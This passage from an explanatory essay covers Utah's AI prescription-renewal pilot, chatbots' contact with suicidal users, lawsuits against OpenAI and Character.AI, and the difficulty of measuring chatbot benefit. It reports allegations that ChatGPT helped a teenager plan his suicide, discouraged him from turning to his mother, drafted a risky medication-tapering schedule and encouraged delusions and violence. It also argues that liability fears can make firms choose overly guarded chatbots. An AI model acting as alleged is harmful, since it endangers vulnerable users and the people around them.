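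Patients were willing to use the service, but it was unclear who had the authority to allow it. The medical board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and in April 2026 most board members asked the state to suspend it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, supported them. State officials refused a day later, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They have since formed a working group with the board. Utah can't waive federal law, which technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it won't intervene.

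### Chatbots and people in distress

General-purpose chatbots reached people in distress without going through any comparable stages. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week.

A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had estimated that perhaps 1,500 of the people who die by suicide each week had been talking to ChatGPT. He reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that about a tenth of the world used ChatGPT. He said that OpenAI probably hadn't saved their lives and could perhaps have said something better. His estimate assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so it can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that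 rate.

Altman came closer to the net-benefit argument in January 2026, after Elon Musk told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. Altman replied that almost a billion people used it, some of them in a very fragile state, and that OpenAI had to protect them while letting everyone else benefit. He then brought up deaths in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Musk himself had once accused critical reporters of killing people by scaring them away from self-driving cars.

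There is some evidence that chatbots help. In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Those students may well be right, but the study had no comparison group and was unlikely to include anyone Replika had failed badly.

In a more rigorous 2025 trial, Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health symptoms either to use Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to wait. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by about half on average among Therabot users with depression, a much larger drop than in the waiting group. But staff monitored the conversations, so the trial is better evidence for a supervised therapy program than for ChatGPT. It was also far too small to show an effect on suicide.

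### Lawsuits over users' deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August, his parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his mother and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody stepped in. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Some of the people who depend most on a chatbot may be among those who talk to it longest.

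OpenAI denied in November that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had been at risk long before he used the chatbot, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The family and OpenAI may both be describing the messages accurately, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and do harm in another.

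Other families have since sued. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several cases, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports a Canadian mother's case over her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit in which a man alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

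Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 more complaints against the company in one week of October, eight of them from state attorneys general, who accused it of a range of illegal conduct. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three of the private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The complaints are allegations and give only one side of each case.

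Some plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's medical advice for serious harm. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that it designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A pastor alleges that its advice led him to put off care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Utah doesn't let Doctronic's AI change a dose. If the parents are right, a general chatbot did something riskier than Utah allows Doctronic's AI to do, and no doctor was involved.

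Benefits can matter in such cases. Under California law, a jury can find a product's design defective if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, and the jury considers whether a safer design was feasible. If a court accepted that a chatbot is a product, a jury could believe that ChatGPT helps more people than it harms and still hold OpenAI liable for not ending a dangerous conversation.

This gives companies a reason to be careful, perhaps too careful. Suppose one version of a chatbot prevents 30 suicides a year and contributes to 10, while a more guarded version prevents 22 and contributes to 4. The first saves 20 lives on balance and the second 18. A company that worried only about lawsuits would choose the second, because nobody sues over the eight additional suicides the first version would have prevented.

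### Why the benefit is harder to measure than on the road

A chatbot's effect on suicides is harder to measure than a self-driving car's effect on crashes. A crash happens at a known time and place, and researchers can divide the number of crashes by the miles driven. Suicide usually has several causes and may come weeks after a conversation that nobody else has read. There is also no equivalent of a death certificate for someone who decides to go on living after talking to a chatbot.

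Comparing chatbot users with everyone else won't help much either. People already in danger may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so a high suicide rate among users wouldn't prove that the chatbot harmed them. It's also unclear what users would have done without it. One might have called a friend or a crisis line, and another might have talked to nobody.

Random assignment would solve these problems in principle, but the trial would have to be very large. If 1 in 1,000 high-risk users would otherwise die by suicide within a year, and a chatbot lowered that rate by a fifth, a trial would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

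Companies therefore tend to measure whether the AI's answers seem right to experts, which is easier than measuring whether people are better off. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its updated model met the company's standards in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent. The agreement rates in Utah are the same kind of measure. OpenAI could learn more by randomly assigning users to different cautious responses and seeing which led more of them to contact a crisis line. With outside researchers and strict privacy rules, it could also compare its records with death registers.

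### How much consent and shared benefit change

Consent counts for more when people know what they are agreeing to. The agreement's list of required disclosures says Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with an AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain, but the list doesn't include how often the AI is wrong. A patient who knew the error rate and could see a doctor instead would have much less to complain about than a walker in case B.

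A distressed 16-year-old is in a very different position. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but ticking a box doesn't show that a parent agreed or that the teenager understood the danger. Adults in a crisis may not be able to judge the risk either. The person harmed also isn't always the user, and other people haven't agreed to take any risk. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a woman's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned.

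Patients don't always share in the benefit, either. Lenskjold and colleagues asked whether hospitals should accept a slightly less accurate AI if it reduced radiologists' workload. Patients would then bear the extra risk, while the hospital would get the immediate gain. In the 2026 focus groups described in *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, participants welcomed faster readings only if patients benefited, for example through shorter waits or more time with their doctors.

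Many patients want a human in charge even when AI benefits them. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a September 2026 study plan, reports that earlier surveys found people's comfort with medical AI depends on a physician supervising the final decision. People could therefore find the last stage of Utah's pilots, where doctors check only a sample, harder to accept than the first, even if the AI's record is good.

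Consent and shared benefit therefore seem to make the argument more acceptable without removing the resistance to machines. The Danish staff accepted about 1.7 times as many mistakes from humans as from AI. The ratio in the car surveys was four or five, but the questions were too different for a close comparison. The eye patients cared far more about accuracy than about who or what provided it. The argument is most persuasive when the patient is an adult who knows the AI's record and would otherwise get no care, but Utah has yet to publish evidence of a benefit for such patients.
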